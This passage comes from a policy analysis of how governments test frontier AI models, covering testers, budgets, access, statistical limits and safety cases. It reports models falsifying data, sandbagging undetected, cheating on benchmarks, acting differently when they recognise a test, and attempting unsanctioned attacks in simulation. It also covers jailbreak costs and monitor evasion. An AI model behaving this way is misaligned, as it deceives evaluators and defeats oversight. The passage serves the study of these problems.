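| Computing power | No public figure | No public figure | Priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips | A public research cluster, CalCompute, is planned |
| Legal power over models | Can demand access, order changes and fine | None of its own | None | Can sue over broken or false statements, but cannot test |
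| Models tested | None announced | Include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 | More than 30 | None |
| Reports on models | None announced | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing | First yearly summary of incidents due in 2027 |

Counts of the AI Office's testers differ slightly. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July. In September, the *New York Times* put it at about 40 and reported that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

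Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to expand its AI Act team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech business site. The think tank Pour Demain recommended the same figure in an earlier study, which Lawfare cites. The Commission would have to add about 30 people a year to reach it. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act on complaints and choose its cases, and to make no systematic checks until it grows.

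Besides testing, these people have to read the reports that developers send in under the code of practice, and somebody has to follow up the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their security since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Only someone who understands how frontier models are monitored can tell whether the answer to the last question is complete.

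The EU's member states are further behind. National authorities are supposed to supervise most AI products, such as hiring software, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models underneath. States had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. Króliński, in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, describes Poland as almost alone in creating a new central authority for the job. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk products to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives the other states time to catch up. Until they do, companies and citizens may bring the AI Office problems that a national regulator should handle.

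California has divided AI regulation among several offices. None is allowed to test models, so none needs engineers who can. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. If a developer reports that a model escaped its controls, the office can record the event and pass on a warning, but it would need outside help to judge whether the developer understood the cause.

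### Budgets beside a developer's spending

AISI has the largest budget of these bodies, but it is shrinking. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, and says this is enough to "maintain current operations". The plan does not adjust for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT can move money between programmes, so ministers could still raise the sum.

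The AI Office's figure is older and less certain. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, compares the €46.5 million behind the AI Office with the £100 million AISI began with. Both are starting sums, and the AI Office's money also has to pay for work unrelated to testing.

Developers spend far more than the government institutes that test their models. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, AISI's yearly budget of about $81 million would last a little over two days, and CAISI's $10 million about six and a half hours. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then.

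The comparison makes the public bodies look worse equipped than they are, because most of a developer's research money goes on building and training models, which a tester doesn't have to do. But testing is becoming more expensive. AISI warned in July that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power the tester uses, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first browser exploit, so a tester who could pay for only ten hours would have reported that it failed.

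As a hypothetical example, if one long hacking attempt costs $10,000 in computing power and a tester needs 200 attempts to cover different targets and allow for luck, evaluating one model would cost $2 million. Five such evaluations would use up CAISSI's budget for the year, leaving nothing for salaries.

### What happened to the US testing centre in 2026

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its current name reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

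In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired them within days, ABC News reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

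Two later news accounts, both based on unnamed officials, describe the White House taking more direct control of the centre's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already invited both men, in about April, to help manage the centre. In November ABC News reported, slightly differently, that officials at the centre had recently been told informally to report to a White House office.

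Critics of the new arrangement fear that politicians will influence judgements about hacking or biological weapons, and that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. A more favourable view is that the centre was too weak where it was. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Officials who see the president's advisers every week may get more attention for a worrying result, and perhaps a larger budget. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

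Both readings could be right, because a testing body can gain influence and lose independence in the same move. The centre had stopped publishing before the October plan became public, so the transfer of the three officials can't have caused it to stop, though Kratsios and Cairncross may have been involved since spring. The lack of publications also makes the critics' fear hard to test, because outsiders can notice a change in tone, or the omission of a model that did badly, only if the centre publishes its results. In November the centre still had $10 million a year and wasn't publishing, so the White House had yet to deliver the benefits that supporters of the move expect.

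### Who gets to test first

Even a well-funded tester can be left waiting for a developer to provide a model. According to DSIT's 2025–26 annual report, AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, but such agreements leave the timing largely to the developer. In September 2026 the US government asked developers to let American agencies test new models before AISI does.

The request does not reduce AISI's testing time if developers finish their models earlier or let both governments test at once. If developers keep their launch dates and make AISI wait, AISI loses a day for every day the US agencies use. Suppose a developer has a testable version five weeks before release. Under Trump's executive order, US agencies can have a model for up to 30 days, which could leave AISI five. That is slightly more than Apollo Research had with Astra, but far less than the eighteen days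 SecureBio needed for GPT-6.2. In five days AISI could probably repeat its standard tests, but it would have little time to follow up a strange result, and the developer would have almost no time to fix any problems AISI found.

Testing later would give AISI a version closer to the one on sale. But the order of access also affects how much the public learns, because AISI publishes many of its results, while CAISI has stopped publishing and the National Security Agency's benchmark is classified. If American tests displace British ones, governments might do as much testing as before but publish less of it.

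Britain could ask the United States for its test results, and the two countries have shared intelligence for decades. AISI would then be relying on American tests, much as governments now rely on developers' tests. It would still need time with the model to check a sample of the results.

The AI Office is less exposed to this competition, because it can demand a model by law.

### How many testers the release schedule requires

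Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Not every developer is that fast, so suppose that five developers each release one model every four weeks, and that a proper evaluation takes six people four weeks. Five evaluations are then always under way, and the government needs 5 × 6 = 30 testers. In general, the number of testers needed is the number of models released per week, times the number of people on each evaluation, times the number of weeks each evaluation takes.

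All the figures below are illustrative.

| Case | Models every four weeks | People per evaluation | Weeks per evaluation | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, one model each | 5 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| The same, but testers spend 30% of their time on leave, training and new methods | 5 | 6 | 4 | 43 |
| The same as the first case, with a deeper evaluation | 5 | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| All five developers release at Google's autumn pace | 11.4 | 6 | 4 | 69 |
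| Full evaluation for two models, a quick check for three | 5 | 6, or 3 for a quick check | 4, or 1 for a quick check | 15 |

The assumed evaluation takes 24 weeks of one person's work, slightly less than METR spent on a single question at Anthropic. A government would need well over 30 people to cover hacking, biology and loss of control to the same depth.

Thirty testers would also have no spare capacity. If a sixth model arrives one month, its evaluation has to wait until a team is free. That team then starts late on its next model, and the delays continue until a developer skips a release. For the same reason, fire brigades employ more people than they need for the average number of fires.

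Hiring more people doesn't shorten every evaluation. Two teams can test hacking and biology at the same time, but extra staff don't make a long hacking attempt run faster, and somebody has to read the results before deciding what to try next. For the deeper evaluation, 60 testers would keep up with the number of models, but they would still deliver each result two weeks after the developer had released its next model.

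Real agencies fall some way short of these numbers. If half of the AI Office's 36 people did nothing but test, they could run three evaluations at a time. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI opened in November 2023, so by the end of that reporting year it had averaged about one model a month. That is about a fifth of the rate in the simplest case, even though AISI is the best-staffed public tester in the table. Many of its technical staff do research rather than routine testing, and it could presumably test faster if ministers wanted it to.

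The cheapest option is to give most models less attention, as in the quick-check case. This halves the number of testers needed, but someone must decide early which models get the full evaluation.

A regulator could also leave most of the testing to the developer and rerun a random sample. The Future Society, Pour Demain and others want something close to this. In an open letter to the European Council, Uuk reports, they point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. If a developer publishes 100 test results, 20 of which are false, and the regulator reruns ten at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 90%. If only one of the 100 is false, the chance drops to 10%, and that one might be the result that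 matters. A rerun also can't find a danger that the developer never tested for.

### Pay, recruitment and help from other countries

Governments compete for engineers who can test frontier models with the companies that build those models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay. The cost could be manageable. If 30 testers each cost an extra $500,000 a year, the total would be $15 million, which is more than CAISSI's entire budget but less than a fifth of AISI's. It may be harder to persuade other civil servants and their ministers that a 30-year-old engineer should earn several times as much as the head of the department.

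Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attracts experts with more than pay. Transformer reports that the British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, compares bodies of this kind to "great startups within government". According to AISI's website, its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, which helps Britain but doesn't increase the number of experts governments have overall.

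The AI Office plans to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Some will run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI products under supervision, and others will take over enforcement work that the EU is centralising, so the plan will add fewer than 53 testers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission's working methods are too slow for the technology. New staff would inherit those methods. In the United States, a Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

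Countries could also share the work. If five governments each ran the 24-week evaluation from the example on the same model, they would use 120 weeks of labour and learn many of the same things. They could instead divide the subjects, with one testing whether the model helps with biological weapons and another whether it helps with hacking, and use some of the saved time to check each other's results. AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. Virkkunen has called for national AI safety bodies to cooperate more closely. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the plan, and the EU supports it.

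The main obstacle to shared testing is a lack of trust. Testers who share detailed findings about a model's hacking ability also show others how to use it, and developers may refuse to provide their models to a dozen governments. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and its request to test models before AISI suggests that it sees early access as something to compete for. Without American cooperation, a shared testing programme would depend on whatever access US developers chose to give it.

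### Contractors, benchmarks and automated testers

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, including tests for chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can start sooner than civil servants and leave when the work ends. The AI Office can also ask its Scientific Panel for advice. The panel's members serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them presumably have other jobs. But according to Lawfare, independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Hiring a contractor mainly changes whose work gets done first when an agency, an Illinois auditor and the developer all want the same few people.

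Standard tests make that scarce expertise go further, because experts write the questions once and a computer can then run them on every new model. In July, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will grade models in selected areas using data that nobody else has, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Companies can build such tests too. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October after developing it with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same answer could help someone develop a drug or make a poison. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier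 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, while the best models answered about 67% correctly. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem gave a small agency comparable results on about as many models as AISI has ever tested, though a score on 600 questions is a much shallower result than weeks of expert probing. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and the first benchmark took 20 months, during which developers replaced their best models several times. Later benchmarks may well be quicker, and Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any field the government cares about.

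Scale has an interest in selling more evaluations, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. The centre chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell accepts that government must interpret the results and decide policy. A careful agency would also write some of the questions itself and keep them from Scale, so it could check whether Meta's models did unusually well on the rest.

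AI systems may reduce the labour of testing more than anything else. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra has already done better than outside testers. AISI has released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point. If agencies use the same software, one can rerun another's test without rebuilding it. If automation halved the labour in each evaluation, the simplest case would need 15 testers instead of 30.

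Agencies would spend some of the saving on computing power, which CAISSI can hardly afford. They would also be using models made by the companies they are checking, or by those companies' rivals. A model might miss faults that it shares with the one under test, so people would still have to read a sample of the transcripts and try their own attacks. Automation also speeds up developers. If AI lets Anthropic improve its models twice as fast, as METR estimated, and that leads to twice as many releases, an agency that has halved its work per model will still need 30 people.

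## Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Even a regulator with unlimited staff and money would have to judge a model from a sample of its outputs. It might run the model thousands of times before release, while the public may run it millions of times a day.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, each run is independent, and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The test can't show whether the true rate is much lower than that, or even zero.

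| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they still allow | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | Up to 150 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | Up to 55 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Up to 1 |

Two of these rows match tests of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI describes in its system card. Apollo Research asked Astra to label data in a simulated research project and found no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor never gave Astra the top severity rating, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

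If each run were a long agent task costing $10, three million clean runs would cost $30 million, three times CAISSI's yearly budget. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

The bound also covers only the situation the tester sampled. When Apollo left out the explanation of the harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That rate is about eleven times the upper bound from the 20,000 clean runs, and the only difference was some text in the prompt. Real users will vary their prompts far more than that, and testers cannot randomly sample requests that people have not yet made.

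Attackers make it harder to show that a model is safe, because they look for the prompts on which it fails. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks. If an attacker tried ten such prompts and each had an independent chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). A real attacker would also learn from each refusal. OpenAI ran the test without its production filters, so an attacker would have more to get past, but an average over a fixed list is still a poor measure of the risk from someone who can keep trying.

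Small risks also add up over long tasks. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 steps. A tester who checks 3,000 single answers and finds none harmful has therefore not shown that the agent is safe to leave running overnight.

Test runs may not be independent either. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests that gave its Claude Haiku 4.5 model opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). One problem was that the tests were many similar variants of three basic scenarios. A thousand such variants may provide little more evidence than three independent trials, and three trials without a failure are consistent with almost any failure rate.

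The count of failures also has to be right. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. OpenAI replaced the public grader for one hacking benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, after finding that it could not reliably tell whether a model had exploited the intended flaw.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor tools, clumsy instructions or too little computing power will record less ability than a determined criminal would find. The AI Security Institute showed in 2026 that the amount of computing power a test allows can also change how fast the best models appear to improve.

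Refusals also hide ability. Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also published an adjusted score of 63.46%. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the company counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which would give about 57% on the same results. All three figures are above OpenAI's warning level of 36.4%, the score of a strong human expert, so the choice of method didn't affect whether Astra exceeded that level, though it could in a closer case. The same commentary suggests that a few of the large jumps in Astra's biology scores may come from the adjustment and not from the model.

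Testers can avoid much of this guesswork if the developer gives them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI used one in its hardest biology tests and gave one to SecureBio. Without such a version, a regulator may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to answer a question or is refusing to.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This shows only that Astra can sandbag well when told to, but it weakens any argument that a low score must reflect low ability.

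Errors in the other direction are common too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI found that Astra solved one ExploitBench task by recalling a different, publicly known flaw in the same software after failing to exploit the one it had been given. In a protein test, some early versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label containing "single_true" that the test's designers had left in the software. Astra still scored 0% on that test, but OpenAI noticed the problem only by reading what the models had written. It has retired the test.

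### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is common among frontier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors at AISI, tested whether twelve models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

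A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Developers look for unprompted mentions of being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo found such mentions in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because these rates were so high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

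OpenAI drew a more favourable conclusion from its replay of staff coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of those runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing that down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may be more aware of tests than its predecessor and less inclined to mention it.

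Anthropic also examines what happens inside its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it. The judge found that Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made Mythos look safer than it is, or by how much.

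Models' awareness of being tested may have only a small effect on their behavior. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they thought they were being observed. It also cites newer work that found limited effects, though all of these studies were in English.

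A less reassuring result came in November, in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). On a task that it could complete by cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and the writer calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the earlier studies may describe a kind of model that developers are already replacing.

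Evaluation awareness also weakens the bound that clean test runs can place on a model's rate of misbehaviour. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the runs in which it doesn't recognise one count. If Astra had recognised half of Apollo's 20,000 clean runs as tests, the bound would double from 0.015% to 0.03%, which a regulator could accept. If it had recognised all of them without saying so, the runs would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the task is real.

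A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. AISI's simulation did this if Astra attacked outside targets only because it thought they were fake.

### What each level of access reveals

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect and retrain the model and see how the developer had built it. Until then, outside testers had mostly worked with queries alone.

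| Access | What a tester can establish | What the tester still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a model can do something dangerous, if a prompt succeeds | Whether a failure comes from the model, a filter or a weak prompt |
| Reasoning traces | How a model reached its answer, and whether it mentioned a test | Anything that the model left out of its written reasoning |
| Internals and training data | Whether suspicion of a test changed the model's behaviour, and whether it had already seen the answers | Whether the developer followed its own rules |
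| Staff and documents | Which tests the developer ran, what it left out and who approved the release | How the model behaves in situations that nobody tested |

Independent testers cannot always tell from an answer which model wrote it. In independent tests of Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answered some of the prompts. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a careless tester could have published one model's results under another's name.

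Reasoning traces solve some of these problems but are becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked its models to follow odd rules in their written reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning ran to roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this much control over its reasoning could in principle keep a plan out of it. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the reasoning behind complex tasks should still be visible.

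A regulator with access to a model's internals could suppress signals of evaluation awareness during a test and see whether the model behaves worse, which queries alone can't show. Li and colleagues describe earlier research that found such signals in the activations of open-weight models, the numbers that a model computes as it works. In other studies, researchers strengthened or suppressed such signals and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

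Training data shows whether a model could have memorised a test's answers, and the developer's records show whether it trained the model on something similar to the test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training. When a test was built affects how much weight a good score deserves, and an outsider can check the timing only with the developer's records.

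Outside testers can now do more than query a model, though their access varies. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It never had that access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. The four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested the model with its hacking filters switched off to see what it would attempt if nothing stopped it. OpenAI's descriptions of this work don't mention access to the weights or training data. METR spoke to Anthropic's staff and read internal documents, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

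The AI Office has the strongest legal claim to all of this. Mills notes that a developer must also remove technical restrictions that hinder the Office's evaluation, which would include filters like those on Fable 5.

### How well safeguards hold against attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results on safeguards for two years, and they show improvement but not that any system is secure. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, found that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied between companies, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours, about 40 times as long (UKTN's *AI safeguards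 improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025)). AISI also reported dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Security Institute's results from 2026 are mixed. In February it reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training by users might undo the effect. In November it warned that a poor choice of attacks in a test can undermine a developer's claim that its monitors are reliable.

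The time or money an attacker needs is a better measure than a failure rate, because it accounts for people who keep trying. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried. For those two, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That sum would deter a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence service. The results are still useful to a regulator, because all four models were tested under identical conditions and two did far worse.

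### Safety cases

Because no single test can establish that a model is safe, some researchers want developers to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 it published an example of a safety case arguing that safeguards prevent misuse.

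A safety case for Astra could not have used the 2024 template, because OpenAI had concluded that the model could carry out serious attacks. It would have had to rely on the safeguards. The main claim might be that ordinary users can't use Astra to attack critical systems. The case would support this with narrower claims that the model refuses to help with such attacks, that filters catch most of what it doesn't refuse, and that OpenAI finds and bans persistent attackers. Each would need its own evidence, and a regulator could ask for more wherever the evidence looked weak.

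Writing the argument down also exposes assumptions that don't appear in a list of test scores. If refusals and filters each miss one attack in 20, both will miss the same attack one time in 400, but only if their failures are unrelated. If the same trick defeats both, the combined rate may be as high as one in 20. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters for this reason. A reviewer with a safety case could ask for a test of whether the separate training worked.

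Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, however. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, and its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. AI developers write safety cases under more commercial pressure than the engineers who assessed the Nimrod, so those safety cases need a reviewer whose job is to look for flaws.

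### Shared tests and the argument over publishing them

Shared standards would at least let regulators compare developers. An international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so it would be hard for other developers to call the standard impractical. On 1 December, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it can't show what a model would do as an agent.

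Standards would help with evaluation awareness too. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the choice of sample could change which model looked most aware. Their software measures how easily models recognise a test. A regulator could use it to discard the tests that models recognise most easily, or give them less weight.

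Jake Taylor wants the US centre to publish some of its evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. In Taylor's plan, the public tests would show what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured. Federal agencies could require the results when they buy AI, just as they already require certification when they buy encryption products. Taylor rejects the objection that publishing the tests helps people evade them. Taylor argues that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are also public, and that people trust them partly for that reason.

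The comparison with ciphers is weaker than it seems, because a language model can get better at passing a test when its designers have read the questions, and a cipher can't. Max Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale AI kept the questions in its DualChem chemistry benchmark private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A regulator could publish its methods, scoring rules and old questions while keeping the current questions secret. Outsiders could then criticise the design of the test, though they would have to trust the regulator about the scores.

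### What a formal proof can cover

Taylor also wants tests to include formal reasoning checks, which use software to confirm that each step of an argument follows from the one before. This works very well in mathematics, where the question and the rules are exact. In engineering, a model could supply a proof that a beam stays within its stress limit under a stated load, but the proof would not show that the load estimate was correct. The checks also cannot show that an answer is harmless, because a valid plan for making a poison would pass.

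Proofs can cover some of the ordinary software around a model. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. A developer could aim for a similar proof that a test environment never sends traffic to an address outside an approved list. Such a proof would not help if people approved the wrong addresses. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access during the hacking tests that led to its own incident in 2026, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

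Proving something about the model itself is much harder. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They could check, for example, that a network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and a handful of numerical inputs. A frontier model has vastly more of both, and nobody knows how to write "never helps a terrorist" as a formula over its inputs and outputs. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

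Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal signals mean. Their findings offer weaker evidence about a wider range of behaviour. They can support a claim that a model recognised a test or was about to produce something harmful, and OpenAI already uses such signals to pause Astra's answers while another system checks them. But a model may be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of it, because they may have looked for the wrong signal.

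### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. One working browser exploit was enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could write one. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and Astra both succeeded in AISI's hardest hacking exercise. This shows that they can do what the exercise requires, but AISI needs a harder one to find their limits.

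A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. A regulator that had seen only those tests might have ruled out an ability that Astra showed in OpenAI's browser test.

Testers can still rule out some dangers with reasonable confidence when a model scores far below the warning level. Astra scored below that level on all four tests OpenAI used to judge whether it could help an expert design a new biological threat. On one, which asks a model to rank how well coronaviruses enter cells, its best score was 0.45 against a warning level of 0.75. On another, about packaging a virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against 0.600, which leaves little margin if the testers failed to draw out its full ability. OpenAI admits that these levels are hard to set, and it chose three of them partly by surveying 14 outside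 experts. The tests also use harmless stand-ins for the real task, so a regulator would have to judge the stand-ins as well as the scores.

Developers' wording often reflects this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive hacking methods and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Both statements describe what Anthropic found. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain.

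A law's burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. The EU's AI Office needs a serious concern before it can order a developer to reduce a risk, and a single good test could provide one. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would have to find a catastrophe imminent, and even a working exploit might not meet that standard. A law modelled on drug approval would make developers show that their models were safe. No developer could show this for a rare catastrophe by testing alone, so the regulator would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

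## Whether the checks still hold after a model is released

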